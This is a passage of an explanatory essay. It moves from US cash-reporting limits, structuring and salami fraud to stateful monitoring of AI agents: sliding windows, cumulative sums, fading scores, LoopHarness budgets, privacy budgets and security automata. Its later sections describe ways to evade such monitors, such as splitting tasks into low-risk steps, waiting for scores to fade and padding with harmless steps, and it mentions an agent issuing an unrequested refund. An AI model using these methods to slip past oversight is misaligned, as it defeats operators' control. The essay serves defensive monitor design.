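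Investigators open few of the reports, but the rest can still be useful because investigators mostly use the collection to look up people they already suspect, and a bank cannot know in advance who those people will be. In GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies, an estimated 91% considered cash reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. In the same survey, however, an estimated 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency.

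Investigators seldom open a case because of a cash report. From 2020 to 2022, institutions filed roughly 18 million of these reports a year, and the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened about 35 cases a year based on them. The total for all agencies must be higher, but few of the others count such cases.

The reports may have a larger effect on people who try to avoid them. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the limit and change their behaviour because of it, which makes them more likely to be detected in other ways. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 structuring activities in suspicious activity reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Some of the customers involved were probably honest. Many bankers told GAO that people sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it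 up because they are uncomfortable giving personal information, and the bank must then consider reporting them for structuring.

FinCEN has estimated that a cash report takes about eight minutes to file, and GAO calculated from its figures that each one costs about $3.40, or $71 million a year for 20.9 million reports. GAO interviewed representatives of 13 banks and credit unions. Three representatives found the estimates reasonable, while others put the cost between $10 and $81 per report. The higher figures include review by managers and compliance staff. The sample is too small to establish an average cost.

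Raising the limit to $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of the cash reports filed in 2023, and adjusting it for inflation would have eliminated at least 90%. Most law enforcement agencies oppose a higher limit, and an estimated 76% said it would harm their ability to fight crime. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations, for instance, said it could be harder to prove that a suspect knew about the limit.

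The access records suggest that the amount of cash is a weak guide to which reports investigators want. In 2023 they opened about 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. The type of business made a bigger difference, but a single national limit doesn't account for it. Agencies other than the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which GAO counted separately, opened 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money-transfer firms and cheque cashers, and 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions.

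### Seizures from people with lawful money

A suspicious activity report does little harm to an honest customer if an investigator reads it and finds nothing wrong. The harm is much greater if the authorities act on the pattern before checking for an innocent explanation. Civil forfeiture lets the government take property without convicting its owner, and between fiscal years 2012 and 2015 the IRS used it to seize assets worth $130.6 million in 649 investigations that were mainly about structuring.

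The inspector general's auditors found that most of the seizures they reviewed involved lawful money from businesses. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 such cases. According to ABA Banking Journal (2017), the money had a lawful source and the auditors identified no tax violation in 83% of the investigations. Another 7.5% involved lawful money but a tax violation, and only 9.4% involved illegal activity or money from an illegal source.

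IRS agents had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to justify the seizures, and in most cases they interviewed the owners only after the seizure. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, but in 43 of these the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered the explanations. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of settling the forfeiture.

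Structuring was a proxy for crimes such as money laundering. The IRS's own manual said the purpose of its seizures was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and more than four in five of these cases failed by that standard. Many of the owners may still have committed structuring, because the offence covers lawful money and they may have avoided the cash report deliberately, as the Supreme Court's shopkeeper did. The 83% is also not a false positive rate, which would require the number of honest depositors whom the IRS left alone.

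In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing lawful money over structuring alone, except in special circumstances. The number of investigations with such seizures had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in 2014, and dropped to 22 in 2015. Congress wrote a similar restriction into law in 2019. These changes limited what the government may do about a suspicious pattern, but banks still have to report it.

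### New guidance and possible changes to the limit

In October 2025, FinCEN and the other regulators said that a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report, even if the same person makes a series of them. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to avoid a cash report. Banks may still use automated monitoring to look for such patterns. The guidance also confirmed that banks need not write down why they decided against filing, or separately review a customer after each report.

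The guidance did not change the law, but it reduces the pressure on banks to file a report on every deposit just under the limit. A bank would still have good reason to report the 1988 customer, who changed tellers and bought similar amounts every day, but not a shop that happened to take in $9,700.

The limit may also change. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher limits for both kinds of report, which would take into account how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026; AML means anti-money-laundering). A long history gives a bank more evidence of what is normal for a customer, so a higher limit for established customers could remove many useless reports. It would also make old accounts more valuable to criminals who can take them over or recruit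 their owners.

An earlier FinCEN analysis, which GAO reported in 2020, suggests that doubling the dollar limits for both kinds of report would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

The reporting limit is now lower for some businesses near the Mexican border. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000. Previously, someone could hand over $9,000 at once without a cash report. Staying below the new limit takes at least ten transactions, which gives staff more chances to notice the splitting. The order also leads to reports on many ordinary customers, such as people who send $1,000 to relatives, but it affects fewer of them than a national $1,000 limit would because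 it covers only certain businesses in one region.

### Thefts too small to notice

Structuring hides a sum the customer already has, while salami fraud hides a theft by taking so little from each victim, or in each transaction, that few people notice or bother to complain. The name comes from cutting a sausage into thin slices.

In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued over small charges on credit and debit cards, ranging from 20 cents to $10. In *FTC v. API Trade*, the agency alleged that the operators had put about $9.5 million of charges on roughly 1.35 million cards over several years, an average of about $7 per card, usually charging each card only once. Cardholders challenged only about 6% of the charges. The operators ran the charges through sham companies and recruited people in the United States to receive the money and send it abroad.

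Each charge, examined alone, looked like an ordinary small purchase. Checking a cardholder's full history would hardly have helped, because most histories contained only one false charge. But thousands of unrelated cardholders complained about the same few sellers. A card processor can detect this pattern by grouping disputes by merchant, unless the operators spread the charges over more merchant accounts than it can link.

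In another case, federal prosecutors in California charged a man in 2008 with collecting the deposits of one cent to about two dollars that online brokerages send to confirm a new customer's bank account. Prosecutors said he had opened some 58,000 brokerage accounts under false names, including cartoon characters' names. He later pleaded guilty. The brokerages had intended to make each payment, but the fraud was in opening so many accounts, so the remedy was to check whether the customers were real people.

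The evidence is much weaker for the best-known version of salami fraud, in which a bank's programmer rounds every customer's interest down to a whole cent and sends the leftover fractions to a private account. The films *Superman III* (1983) and *Office Space* (1999) both use the idea, and books on computer crime have repeated it since the 1970s. These retellings typically lack a named bank or a court record, so they are poor evidence that anyone carried out the scheme as described. The arithmetic is sound, though, and the scheme is a simple example of how totals can reveal a theft that is too small to notice in individual entries.

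### Finding a loss in the totals

Reconciliation means comparing a recorded total with an independent figure for what the total should be. For example, a shop counts the cash in its till at the end of the day and compares it with the opening cash, plus cash sales, minus refunds and other cash paid out. If $80 is missing, the manager knows something went wrong, even without having found a suspicious sale.

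Suppose a bank pays monthly interest on one million accounts. If it rounds each payment to the nearest cent, the error on any account is at most half a cent and is as likely to favour the customer as the bank, so the errors mostly cancel. If they are independent and evenly spread, one error has a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 0.29 cents, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.29 × √1,000,000 cents, or about $2.90.

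If a programmer rounds every payment down, each customer loses half a cent on average and never a full cent, so no customer's statement looks wrong. But the total paid is about $5,000 too low, while rounding to the nearest cent rarely changes the total by even $10.

More generally, let T be the total stolen, N the number of entries in the books, and σ the standard deviation of the honest error in one entry. If the errors are independent and average zero, the loss stands out from ordinary variation by a factor of

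z = T / (σ√N).

This formula does not include the size of each theft, so in a given set of books, $5,000 taken in half-cents is as visible in the total as $5,000 taken at once. Splitting a theft into smaller amounts therefore hides it from a check on individual entries but not from a check on the total.

The independent figure is essential. If the programmer pays the stolen $5,000 into an account at the same bank, the total interest paid to all accounts is correct again, and comparing the grand totals doesn't reveal the theft. An auditor would have to recalculate the interest on each account from its balance, and would then find that the programmer's account had received $5,000 more than its balance could have earned.

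Reconciliation also works badly when honest errors do not cancel out. A warehouse that loses between 1% and 2% of its stock to breakage every year can't use its annual count to detect the theft of another 0.1%. The formula fails because breakage always reduces the stock, so adding more entries does not average it away.

A fraud case from Los Angeles shows why the comparison figure should come from a source that the offender does not control. In 1998 prosecutors charged four men with installing chips that made petrol pumps overstate how much fuel customers received. The chips reportedly gave correct readings at five and ten gallons, the amounts inspectors usually tested. The offenders controlled the pumps' displays but not the size of customers' tanks, and the scheme came to light after customers complained that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold.

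Reconciliation can show that money is missing, but only after the loss, and finding the person responsible takes further investigation. Frequent reconciliation limits the loss. A bank that checks interest every month would lose about $5,000 to the rounding scheme before noticing, while one that checks once a year would lose about $60,000.

### What carries over to AI agents

A company can total its agents' payments much as a bank totals cash. The most useful detail to copy is that banks calculate totals both for the person who carries the money and for the person who benefits. An agent's operator could likewise total payments and exported records by the account that gave the instruction and by the destination. If three agents each send 400 customer records to the same outside address, they stay under a limit of 500 records per agent but exceed the same limit per destination. The formula for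 unreported cash also applies to such limits. A daily limit on each agent allows a total equal to that limit multiplied by the number of agents and days, unless the operator also sets a limit that covers a longer period or several agents together.

Checking outcome totals also works well for monitoring agents, and the monitor doesn't need to recognise any harmful step. A company can compare the refunds its support agents issued with the refunds that customers accepted and authorised staff approved. The unrequested $500 refund from the first section would appear as a payment with no matching approval. The approvals must be in a system that the agent cannot edit, for the same reason that the petrol pump's display could not be used to check the pump.

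Banks can add up deposits because they are all measured in dollars, but the steps of most harmful tasks have no common unit. A network scan and a password test, for example, do not add up to any fixed amount of danger. Copied records can be counted, but a hundred medical histories matter more than a hundred office addresses. A company can assign points to risky steps and add those up, but the points are estimates, and an error in the points for one step affects every total that includes it.

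Another large difference is that US law requires banks to verify their customers' identities and penalises banks that fail to monitor them. Many AI services ask for little more than an email address and a means of payment, so one person can more easily appear as several, and monitors also have to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Splitting also carries a heavier penalty at a bank, where a person can go to prison just for splitting cash to avoid a report, even if the money is lawful. A user who splits a request to an AI service usually risks only losing the account, unless the finished task is itself a crime.

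Banks also have much more time. A thirty-day deadline for filing a report is acceptable when the report is meant to help an investigator, and the money trail often stays useful for years. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported moved far faster. A monitor that detected such a campaign a month later could help identify the attackers, but it could not undo the data theft.

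## Running totals, budgets and risk scores that persist

A bank's daily cash total resets every business day. For any running total, whether of an agent's payments or of points for risky steps, the hard part is deciding when old steps should stop counting. If they stop too soon, a patient person can avoid the check by spreading the steps out over time, but a total that never drops old steps will eventually flag honest people who do a lot of work.

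### Fixed and sliding windows

A window is the stretch of time, or the number of steps, over which a check adds things up. A fixed window starts at set times, such as midnight. Suppose an agent may pay out $10,000 per calendar day, and it pays $9,000 at 23:00 and again at 01:00. Both payments pass because each day's total is $9,000, yet $18,000 has left the account in two hours. A sliding window covers the 24 hours before each new payment. At 01:00 it still includes the first payment, so the total would be $18,000 and the check blocks the second.

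A fixed window can let through up to twice its limit around the time it resets. A sliding window never lets through more than its limit in any period as long as the window, but the monitor has to store the time and amount of each recent payment. Storing hourly subtotals instead takes less space, and puts the start of the window off by at most an hour.

Neither kind of window stops slow splitting. An agent that pays $9,000 every other day stays within the daily limit but pays out $135,000 in 30 days. A second window that allows $40,000 over 30 days would block the fifth payment. Operators can run several windows at once to limit splitting at different paces.

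Some windows count steps instead of hours. *FinHarness* (2026), a safeguard for finance agents, stores the risk scores of the last five steps and uses them to decide whether a cheap or a more advanced language model should review the next action. Five harmless steps would push a suspicious one out of the window. A window measured in hours would keep the suspicious step unless the agent waited for it to expire. FinHarness also keeps a separate score for the user's requests, which lasts the whole session and fades gradually. It gives the agent warnings from that score as evidence, but the agent can still go ahead.

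### The cumulative sum test

A window gives full weight to every step inside it and none to older steps. The cumulative sum test avoids this abrupt cutoff. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published it in 1954 for quality control in factories, where a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment can make parts that each look acceptable.

After each step, the monitor calculates

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k), starting from S₀ = 0,

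where xᵢ is the risk score of step i and k is an allowance for ordinary activity. It raises an alarm when S goes above a threshold h. Steps that score more than k push the sum up, and steps that score less bring it down. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long harmless history doesn't build up credit for later misuse.

Suppose k = 0.3 and h = 1, and every step scores 0.4. Each step adds 0.1, so S is exactly 1 after ten steps and the alarm comes at step 11. The table shows the results for other scores. A stateless check with a threshold of 1 would not raise an alarm in any of these cases.

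| Score of each step | Alarm at step | Total score by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 0.35 | 21 | 7.35 |
| 0.3 | never | no limit |

Finer splitting delays the alarm and lets more through before it sounds. The test still limits the pace, because until then the scores of any n consecutive steps add up to at most h + kn, which is 31 for 100 steps with these settings. An operator can treat k as the allowance per step and h as a reserve for busy moments.

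The allowance also applies to harmless steps, so an agent can use them to lower the sum. If it alternates between steps that score 0.5 and steps that score 0, the sum rises to 0.2 and drops back to zero every time. The operator could grant the allowance per hour instead, so that filler steps no longer help, but the agent could then lower the sum by waiting.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to conversations in which a user gradually leads a language model towards a harmful answer. Before each reply, a small network estimates the risk from the model's internal activity. The system subtracts the average for harmless conversations from each estimate and keeps a running total of the differences. If the total is close to the threshold, another component simulates possible continuations of the conversation and can raise the alarm early.

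On the largest of three test sets, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks with a false positive rate of 7.9%. On average, it raised the alarm 1.11 turns before the model complied. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately had false positive rates between 14.7% and 22.4%, and on average they raised the alarm after the model had complied.

The cumulative sum contributed less than this comparison suggests. When Yan and colleagues removed it, the false positive rate rose to 13.8%, but recall also rose, to 93.8%, and the alarms came earlier. Because both rates rose, the figures don't show whether accumulation catches more attacks at the same false positive rate. The conversations also lasted only about five turns each, so the results provide little evidence about attacks spread over long periods.

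Yan and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that the cumulative sum test detects a change with the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that scores follow one known pattern before the change and another known pattern after it. That assumption is reasonable for a worn machine part, but a person who splits an action on purpose can choose steps that score below k, and the proof does not cover that case.

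### Scores that fade and totals that never reset

Many monitors let old evidence fade by multiplying the previous score by a number below one before adding the new step:

Rᵢ = 0.9 × Rᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ.

If every step scores 0.09, R climbs towards 0.9 but never passes it, because at 0.9 fading would remove 0.09 per step, the same amount each new step adds. An alarm set at 1 would therefore never go off. Without fading, the total would reach 9 after 100 steps.

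With a fading factor d, the running total from steady steps of size x approaches a ceiling of x / (1 − d). Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling for steps of 0.09 from 0.9 to 9, and the alarm comes at step 12. But steps of 0.009 then have a ceiling of 0.9 and never trigger the alarm. Slower fading reduces the amount that can pass per step, but it is never a complete defence.

A total that never resets would catch even those steps, but it would also flag honest users for how much they use the service, because classifiers rarely give harmless work a score of exactly zero. If harmless steps average 0.01 each and the alarm is set at 9, an honest user reaches it after about 900 steps, which takes 18 days at 50 steps a day. At five steps a week, it would take more than three years.

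Dividing the total by the number of steps removes this bias, but the score then doesn't rise when risky behavior persists. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that when every turn of a conversation has the same score, a weighted average equals that score however long the conversation is. An average also can't exceed the highest score in it. If the alarm threshold is 0.7, twenty turns that each score 0.5 still average 0.5, the same as a single turn, and don't trigger the alarm.

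Corll's replacement starts from the highest score and adds up to 0.45, depending on the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern. It adds more if the conversation matches several kinds of pattern or the scores keep rising. Four turns that score 0.5 each now give a total of 0.95. In a test on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, this formula detected 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, as in the first section's example, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be for actual attacks.

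The attacks in this test were also easy to recognise, since Corll built most of them from sentences that matched the suspicious patterns. On two other collections of attacks, which used innocent wording, recall was 0%. That result is more relevant to splitting, where each step is meant to look harmless. If every step scores zero, no method of adding up the scores can detect the attack. The formula also uses the share of suspicious turns, not their number, so forty suspicious turns out of forty count the same as four out of four, and adding harmless turns lowers the share.

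A monitor can also test whether risk scores rise over a session. *HoneyRoute* (2026), which describes a system for sending suspected attackers to a decoy model, found that scores in harmless sessions often stayed just below the alarm threshold throughout. A running total would soon flag these sessions. Scores in attack sessions rose from turn to turn, and a test for a rising trend caught all 14 attacks in one experiment while flagging 3.3% of harmless sessions. In eight of the 14, however, the alarm came only at the final harmful request. A trend test also misses a split action whose steps all have the same low score, which is the case a running total handles best.

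Any test of a running total should check whether session length alone separates harmful sessions from harmless ones. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, every harmful session has three user turns and every harmless session has one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* points out that a program that only counted turns would classify them all correctly. In the paper's own test set, both kinds of session have eight turns.

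The most favourable result for session memory comes from *NEXUS* (2026), a safety layer that checks agents' tool calls. Its session memory keeps a running cost total, a count of repeated unsafe attempts, and lists of the permissions used and sensitive items exposed so far. With this memory, it caught the critical turn in all 95 unsafe sessions, up from none without it, and flagged none of 25 legitimate sessions. However, the researchers wrote the test sessions themselves to cover patterns that the new features track directly, such as gradual access to sensitive data. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 13.6%.

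### Agents that start afresh

Even a well-designed running total fails if it resets between runs. This is common in autonomous loops, where an agent receives one goal and works unattended through many iterations, each time finding tasks, carrying them out, checking the results and saving notes for later. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety Does Not Compose* that the agent's notes survive from one iteration to the next, while the usual safeguards reset their risk state at the start of each trajectory. Someone can therefore advance a harmful task over several iterations without the safeguard counting the risk from earlier ones.

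The risk from a small weakness can also grow with repetition. If a safeguard fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure passes one half after 14 iterations (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). Wu and colleagues warn that independence is often a poor assumption, because a fixed rule blocks the same request every time. In one of their experiments, attacks on an agent with ordinary safeguards succeeded in 2.9% of five-iteration runs and in 6.2% of both ten-iteration and 20-iteration runs. If the risk per iteration had stayed constant at the level implied by the five-iteration runs, attacks would have succeeded in about 11% of the 20-iteration runs.

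Their main theoretical result doesn't need such an assumption. Suppose that everything a monitor receives over all iterations of an attack has exactly the same probability distribution as what it receives during some harmless run. The monitor must then raise alarms equally often in both, so if it catches 90% of these attacks, it also flags 90% of the matching harmless runs. A more capable monitor would do no better, nor would one that stored the same records for longer.

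Only evidence from outside those records can distinguish the two. For example, an operator may reject a task that later comes back with a signed authorisation. The task is legitimate if the operator signed the authorisation after the rejection, but not if the signature is older. Because the task and the agent's actions can be identical in both cases, telling them apart requires a dated record of rejections.

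This extends the argument about matched benign requests from single steps to whole runs and makes the condition explicit. A monitor that resets doesn't automatically meet the condition, because the agent's saved notes may bring earlier fragments back into view. A monitor with a long memory may still meet it if what it stores is the same as what a harmless run would produce.

### When risk should stop fading

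An obvious repair is to carry a fading risk score from one iteration to the next. Wu and colleagues show that an attacker can simply wait. Their score follows the rule

Qᵢ = max(rᵢ, g × Qᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the new risk found in iteration i and g is the fading factor. A gate blocks sensitive tasks while Q is at least θ. If evidence of size ρ closes the gate and nothing else happens, the gate reopens after

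w = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/g)⌋ + 1

iterations, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and g = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 after one iteration and 0.392 after two, so w = 2. If g were 0.95, the wait would be ten iterations. In both cases it stays the same whether the loop runs for 20 iterations or 20,000, so a longer run gives an attacker more opportunities at no extra cost.

LoopHarness, the defence that Wu and colleagues built, stops the risk score from fading once any flag on a fixed list has fired. At that point g becomes 1 and the score can no longer fall. A high score alone never triggers this. The flags mark violations that a rule can establish without relying on a model, such as resubmitting rejected work, forging the source of a task, tampering with saved memory and marking untrusted content as trusted without a signature.

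This separation protects honest work. Deleting a database is a high-impact action, but if the operator authorised it, the deletion is not evidence of an attack and should not count against the agent later. LoopHarness sends such actions for closer review and adds nothing to the lasting score. It treats a reviewer's uncertainty the same way. However, suspicious evidence that triggers no flag still fades, so protection against attacks depends on how complete the list of flags is.

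The rule also uses a maximum where the earlier formulas used a sum, so a hundred iterations with a risk of 0.3 each leave Q at 0.3. One serious warning stays in the score, but many slight ones don't add up. LoopHarness counts repeated actions separately, with budgets.

### A limit on unauthorised actions

The budgets apply to irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting a record. LoopHarness checks each one against the operator's written policy. It counts those that fail the check, along with any that it can link to evidence of an attack, and halts the loop when the count reaches a budget. A separate reviewer model looks for unauthorised actions that the written policy failed to exclude. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

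B + m − 1 + m/δ.

B is the budget, and m is the maximum number of irreversible actions the agent can take, both in one iteration and between two budget checks. δ is the minimum probability that the reviewer catches an iteration containing an unauthorised action that passed the policy check.

Suppose the loop halts when the count reaches B = 3, each iteration has at most m = 2 actions, and the reviewer has at least a δ = 0.5 chance of catching an iteration with hidden violations. At the last check before the halt, the count is at most 2. The agent can take two more actions before the next check, which brings the count to at most 4, or B + m − 1. On average, at most two iterations with hidden violations occur before the reviewer catches one and the loop halts. These add at most 4 more actions, or m/δ, so the limit on the average total is 8.

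The formula does not include the length of the loop, so the limit is the same for ten iterations and ten thousand. The limit applies to the average across runs, so a single run can exceed it. With these numbers, the chance of ten or more hidden violations is at most 1 in 16.

Wu and colleagues assume that every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and that nothing lowers the count, even a restart or a restored backup. They also assume that the reviewer catches hidden violations with probability at least δ, whatever has happened before. This last assumption is the weakest. If δ were 0.01, the limit would rise from 8 to 204. In a test with 18 variations of an attack that adapted to the defence, LoopHarness stopped 50.8% of attempts at its lowest, or 39.2% when the reviewer was the same model as the agent. These rates cover all attempts, not only hidden violations, so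 they do not measure δ.

The first half of the limit, B + m − 1, doesn't depend on any model, so it would hold even if the reviewer were helping the attacker. But the formula counts every action equally, so a $1 million transfer uses as much of the budget as a $10 transfer. It also counts only actions that the operator would call unauthorised, so it doesn't limit harm that results entirely from steps the operator would approve individually.

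### How LoopHarness performed

Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness and five other systems on 200 harmless tasks in simulated environments, placing each task in a run of ten iterations. They attacked every task in five ways, for a total of 1,000 attacks on each system, and changed only the surrounding records, such as the date of an authorisation. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and 88.4% to 97.6% of the time against the other systems. LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the same tasks when there was no attack.

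The gap shows how much the outside records matter, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of attack. Each attack targeted one component of LoopHarness, and removing that component raised the attack's success rate by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. The other systems lacked the records needed to recognise the violation. A bare agent completed 97.4% of the harmless tasks and 97.6% of the attacks, so the attacks succeeded about as often as the agent could do the work. All the results come from one choice of models and one random seed.

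A separate experiment tested the waiting strategy. One piece of evidence closed the gate, and the attacker then waited before trying the blocked task. The table shows the attack's success rate as a percentage.

| Treatment of old risk | Wait of 1 iteration | Wait of 2 | Wait of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every iteration | 97.5 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| Fades by a factor of 0.7 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Stops fading after a flag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

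The fading score failed at two iterations, as the formula predicts. But if risk never fades and nobody can clear it, anyone who can cause a single violation can stop the agent from working. When an attacker tried only to trigger a flag, LoopHarness completed all the tasks in 0.0% of runs, while an agent with ordinary safeguards completed them in every run. LoopHarness also recorded no forced halt in these runs, so it would not have called the operator. Wu and colleagues conclude that a person needs a secure way to clear the risk for a particular task.

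### Questions that reveal a secret together

Unlike points for risky steps, the privacy loss from a database query can be calculated exactly, and a theorem allows the losses from several queries to be added.

Suppose a payroll database only allows queries about groups of at least ten people. An analyst asks for the total pay of all 50 people in an office and gets $3,100,000, then asks for the total pay of the 49 who joined before June and gets $3,018,000. Both queries are allowed, but the $82,000 difference is the pay of the one person who joined in June.

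Query auditing is a stateful check for such cases. Before answering a question, the auditor checks whether the answer would reveal a secret when combined with earlier answers. It would refuse to release the second total. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), the two main problems with such restrictions are that tracking all previous questions takes a great deal of computation and that users who work together can divide the questions among themselves.

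Refusals can also reveal secret information. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* illustrates this with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The largest can't be below 5. If it were above 5, the auditor could answer safely, because several possibilities would remain for the other two numbers. The auditor therefore refuses only if the largest is exactly 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

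A refusal can also reveal secrets when combined with an answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, each secret number lies between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two. Only a sum near 0 or 200 would reveal them that precisely, so both must be near 0 or both near 100. The auditor then says that the second and third add up to 50. The second therefore can't be near 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

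Simulatable auditing solves this by making refusals predictable. The auditor decides whether to answer using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the secret data. Users could work out the decision themselves, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. In the example with the sum of 15, the auditor would have to refuse the question about the largest number every time, because one possible answer would give the secret away. The drawback is that it also refuses when the true answer would have been safe. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes an auditor that takes into account what each refusal reveals when it decides whether to answer the next question.

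The same reasoning applies to AI monitors. A refusal that depends on hidden information reveals some of it, and a user can retry with a slightly different request to learn more.

### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy replaces the choice between answering and refusing with random noise. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's data. A method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any set A of possible answers,

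Pr[M(D) is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in A].

When ε is small, the answers would be almost as likely if any one person's data were removed, so they reveal little about that person. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any answer by at most about 11%.

Under the basic composition theorem, answers with privacy losses ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ have a combined privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ. The noise in each answer is independent, so the factors by which the answers can change a probability multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). This still holds if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The operator can therefore set a total budget of 1 and allow ten questions with a privacy loss of 0.1 each. The ten answers together can change a probability by a factor of at most about 2.7.

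This protects the June recruit's salary. If the database caps each salary at $200,000 and uses 0.1 of privacy budget for each total, a standard method adds noise with an average size of $2 million. The difference between the two totals then reveals almost nothing about an $82,000 salary, but the noise also makes a $3.1 million total useless. Privacy budgets work best for questions about large groups. For a company with 20,000 staff and a $1.3 billion payroll, the same noise would be an error of about 0.15%.

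A budget also avoids the problem with refusals. The database stops answering when the budget runs out, and the analyst already knows how much of it each question uses. But the budget has to cover everyone who might pool their answers. If five cooperating analysts each have a budget of 1, their combined limit is 5, and the factor of 2.7 becomes 148. A shared budget prevents this, although one busy analyst can use up what the others need. More refined composition theorems allow more questions for the same protection, but the budget still runs out.

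### A leakage limit for model answers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* extends this idea to language models. The secret is now the answer to a forbidden question, and the cost of a conversation is how much closer it brings someone to that answer. If p is the person's belief in the correct answer before the conversation and p′ is the belief afterwards, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′/p).

The factor p′ gives more weight to a confident final belief. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

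Glukhov and colleagues used this measure to compare splitting with a jailbreak, which tries to make the model answer the forbidden question directly. Small models acted as attackers, sending questions to a larger model behind a safety filter. For one attacking model, average leakage on hazardous biology questions was 0.95 with splitting and 0.43 with the jailbreak. Of about six exchanges per attack, the filter flagged an average of 0.34 with splitting and 1.15 with the jailbreak. Splitting's advantage was less consistent on chemistry questions, where it was statistically significant for only one of the two attacking models.

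They then prove a counterpart to the composition theorem. If each answer leaks at most ε in the worst case, k answers together leak at most

kε + a term for dependence between the answers.

That second term matters a great deal for compositional splitting. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. One answer gives a random digit, 4, and another gives the last digit of the sum of 7 and 4, which is 1. Each answer alone is equally likely to be any digit, so it reveals nothing about the secret, and kε is zero. The two answers together reveal the secret completely, so all the leakage is in the dependence term.

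The term disappears if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, or if the secret determines them completely. The random digit in the example meets neither condition. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* suggests that the conditions could hold when a question has one true answer and everything the model reveals follows from that answer. In that case, the leakage from single answers adds up as it does in differential privacy. For other tasks, an operator who adds up the leakage from single answers may miss most of the danger.

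The paper also describes a mechanism to enforce the limit, in which the service returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty message. It sets t to ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single answer, with t capped at 1. If the worst answer would leak 1 and the operator wants to allow a total of 1 over ten answers, ε is 0.1 and t is 10%. Honest users would then lose 90% of the answers that the mechanism covers.

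Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any mechanism with such a guarantee limits how useful the service can be to people who make matched benign requests. The mechanism needs no memory of earlier questions, but someone still has to count the answers because the guarantee covers only k of them.

Applying the limit is harder than applying a privacy budget. A database operator chooses how much noise to add and can calculate exactly how much of the budget each answer uses. A model provider would need to know the most information that could leak, given any possible question and anything an attacker might already believe, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate that for a general-purpose model.

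## Rules that forbid combinations of permitted actions

Running totals and privacy budgets need a number for each step, and for most steps nobody can calculate a reliable one. But some combinations of steps are risky enough to forbid, such as reading a confidential file and then sending data outside the company. A monitor can enforce such a rule with only a record of earlier actions, without scoring any step or inferring what the agent intends.

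### Security automata

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. He wrote each rule as a security automaton, which is a set of states and the permitted moves between them. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a move for the current state and the proposed step. If it does, the step goes ahead and the state may change. If it doesn't, the monitor halts the program.

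One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. A version for an office agent needs three states. The agent starts in Clear, moves to Restricted when it reads a confidential file, and moves to Halted if it then tries to send data outside.

| State | Read a confidential file | Send data outside | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Allow, move to Restricted | Allow | Allow |
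| Restricted | Allow | Block, move to Halted | Allow |
| Halted | Block | Block | Block |

Suppose the agent emails a supplier, reads the salary file, writes an internal summary and emails the supplier again. The monitor allows the first email and blocks the second. If the two emails were identical, a stateless check couldn't tell them apart. The monitor never moves from Restricted back to Clear, so the agent can't escape the rule by waiting or adding harmless steps, as it could if the monitor used a risk score that fades. The monitor stores only one of three values, however long the run lasts.

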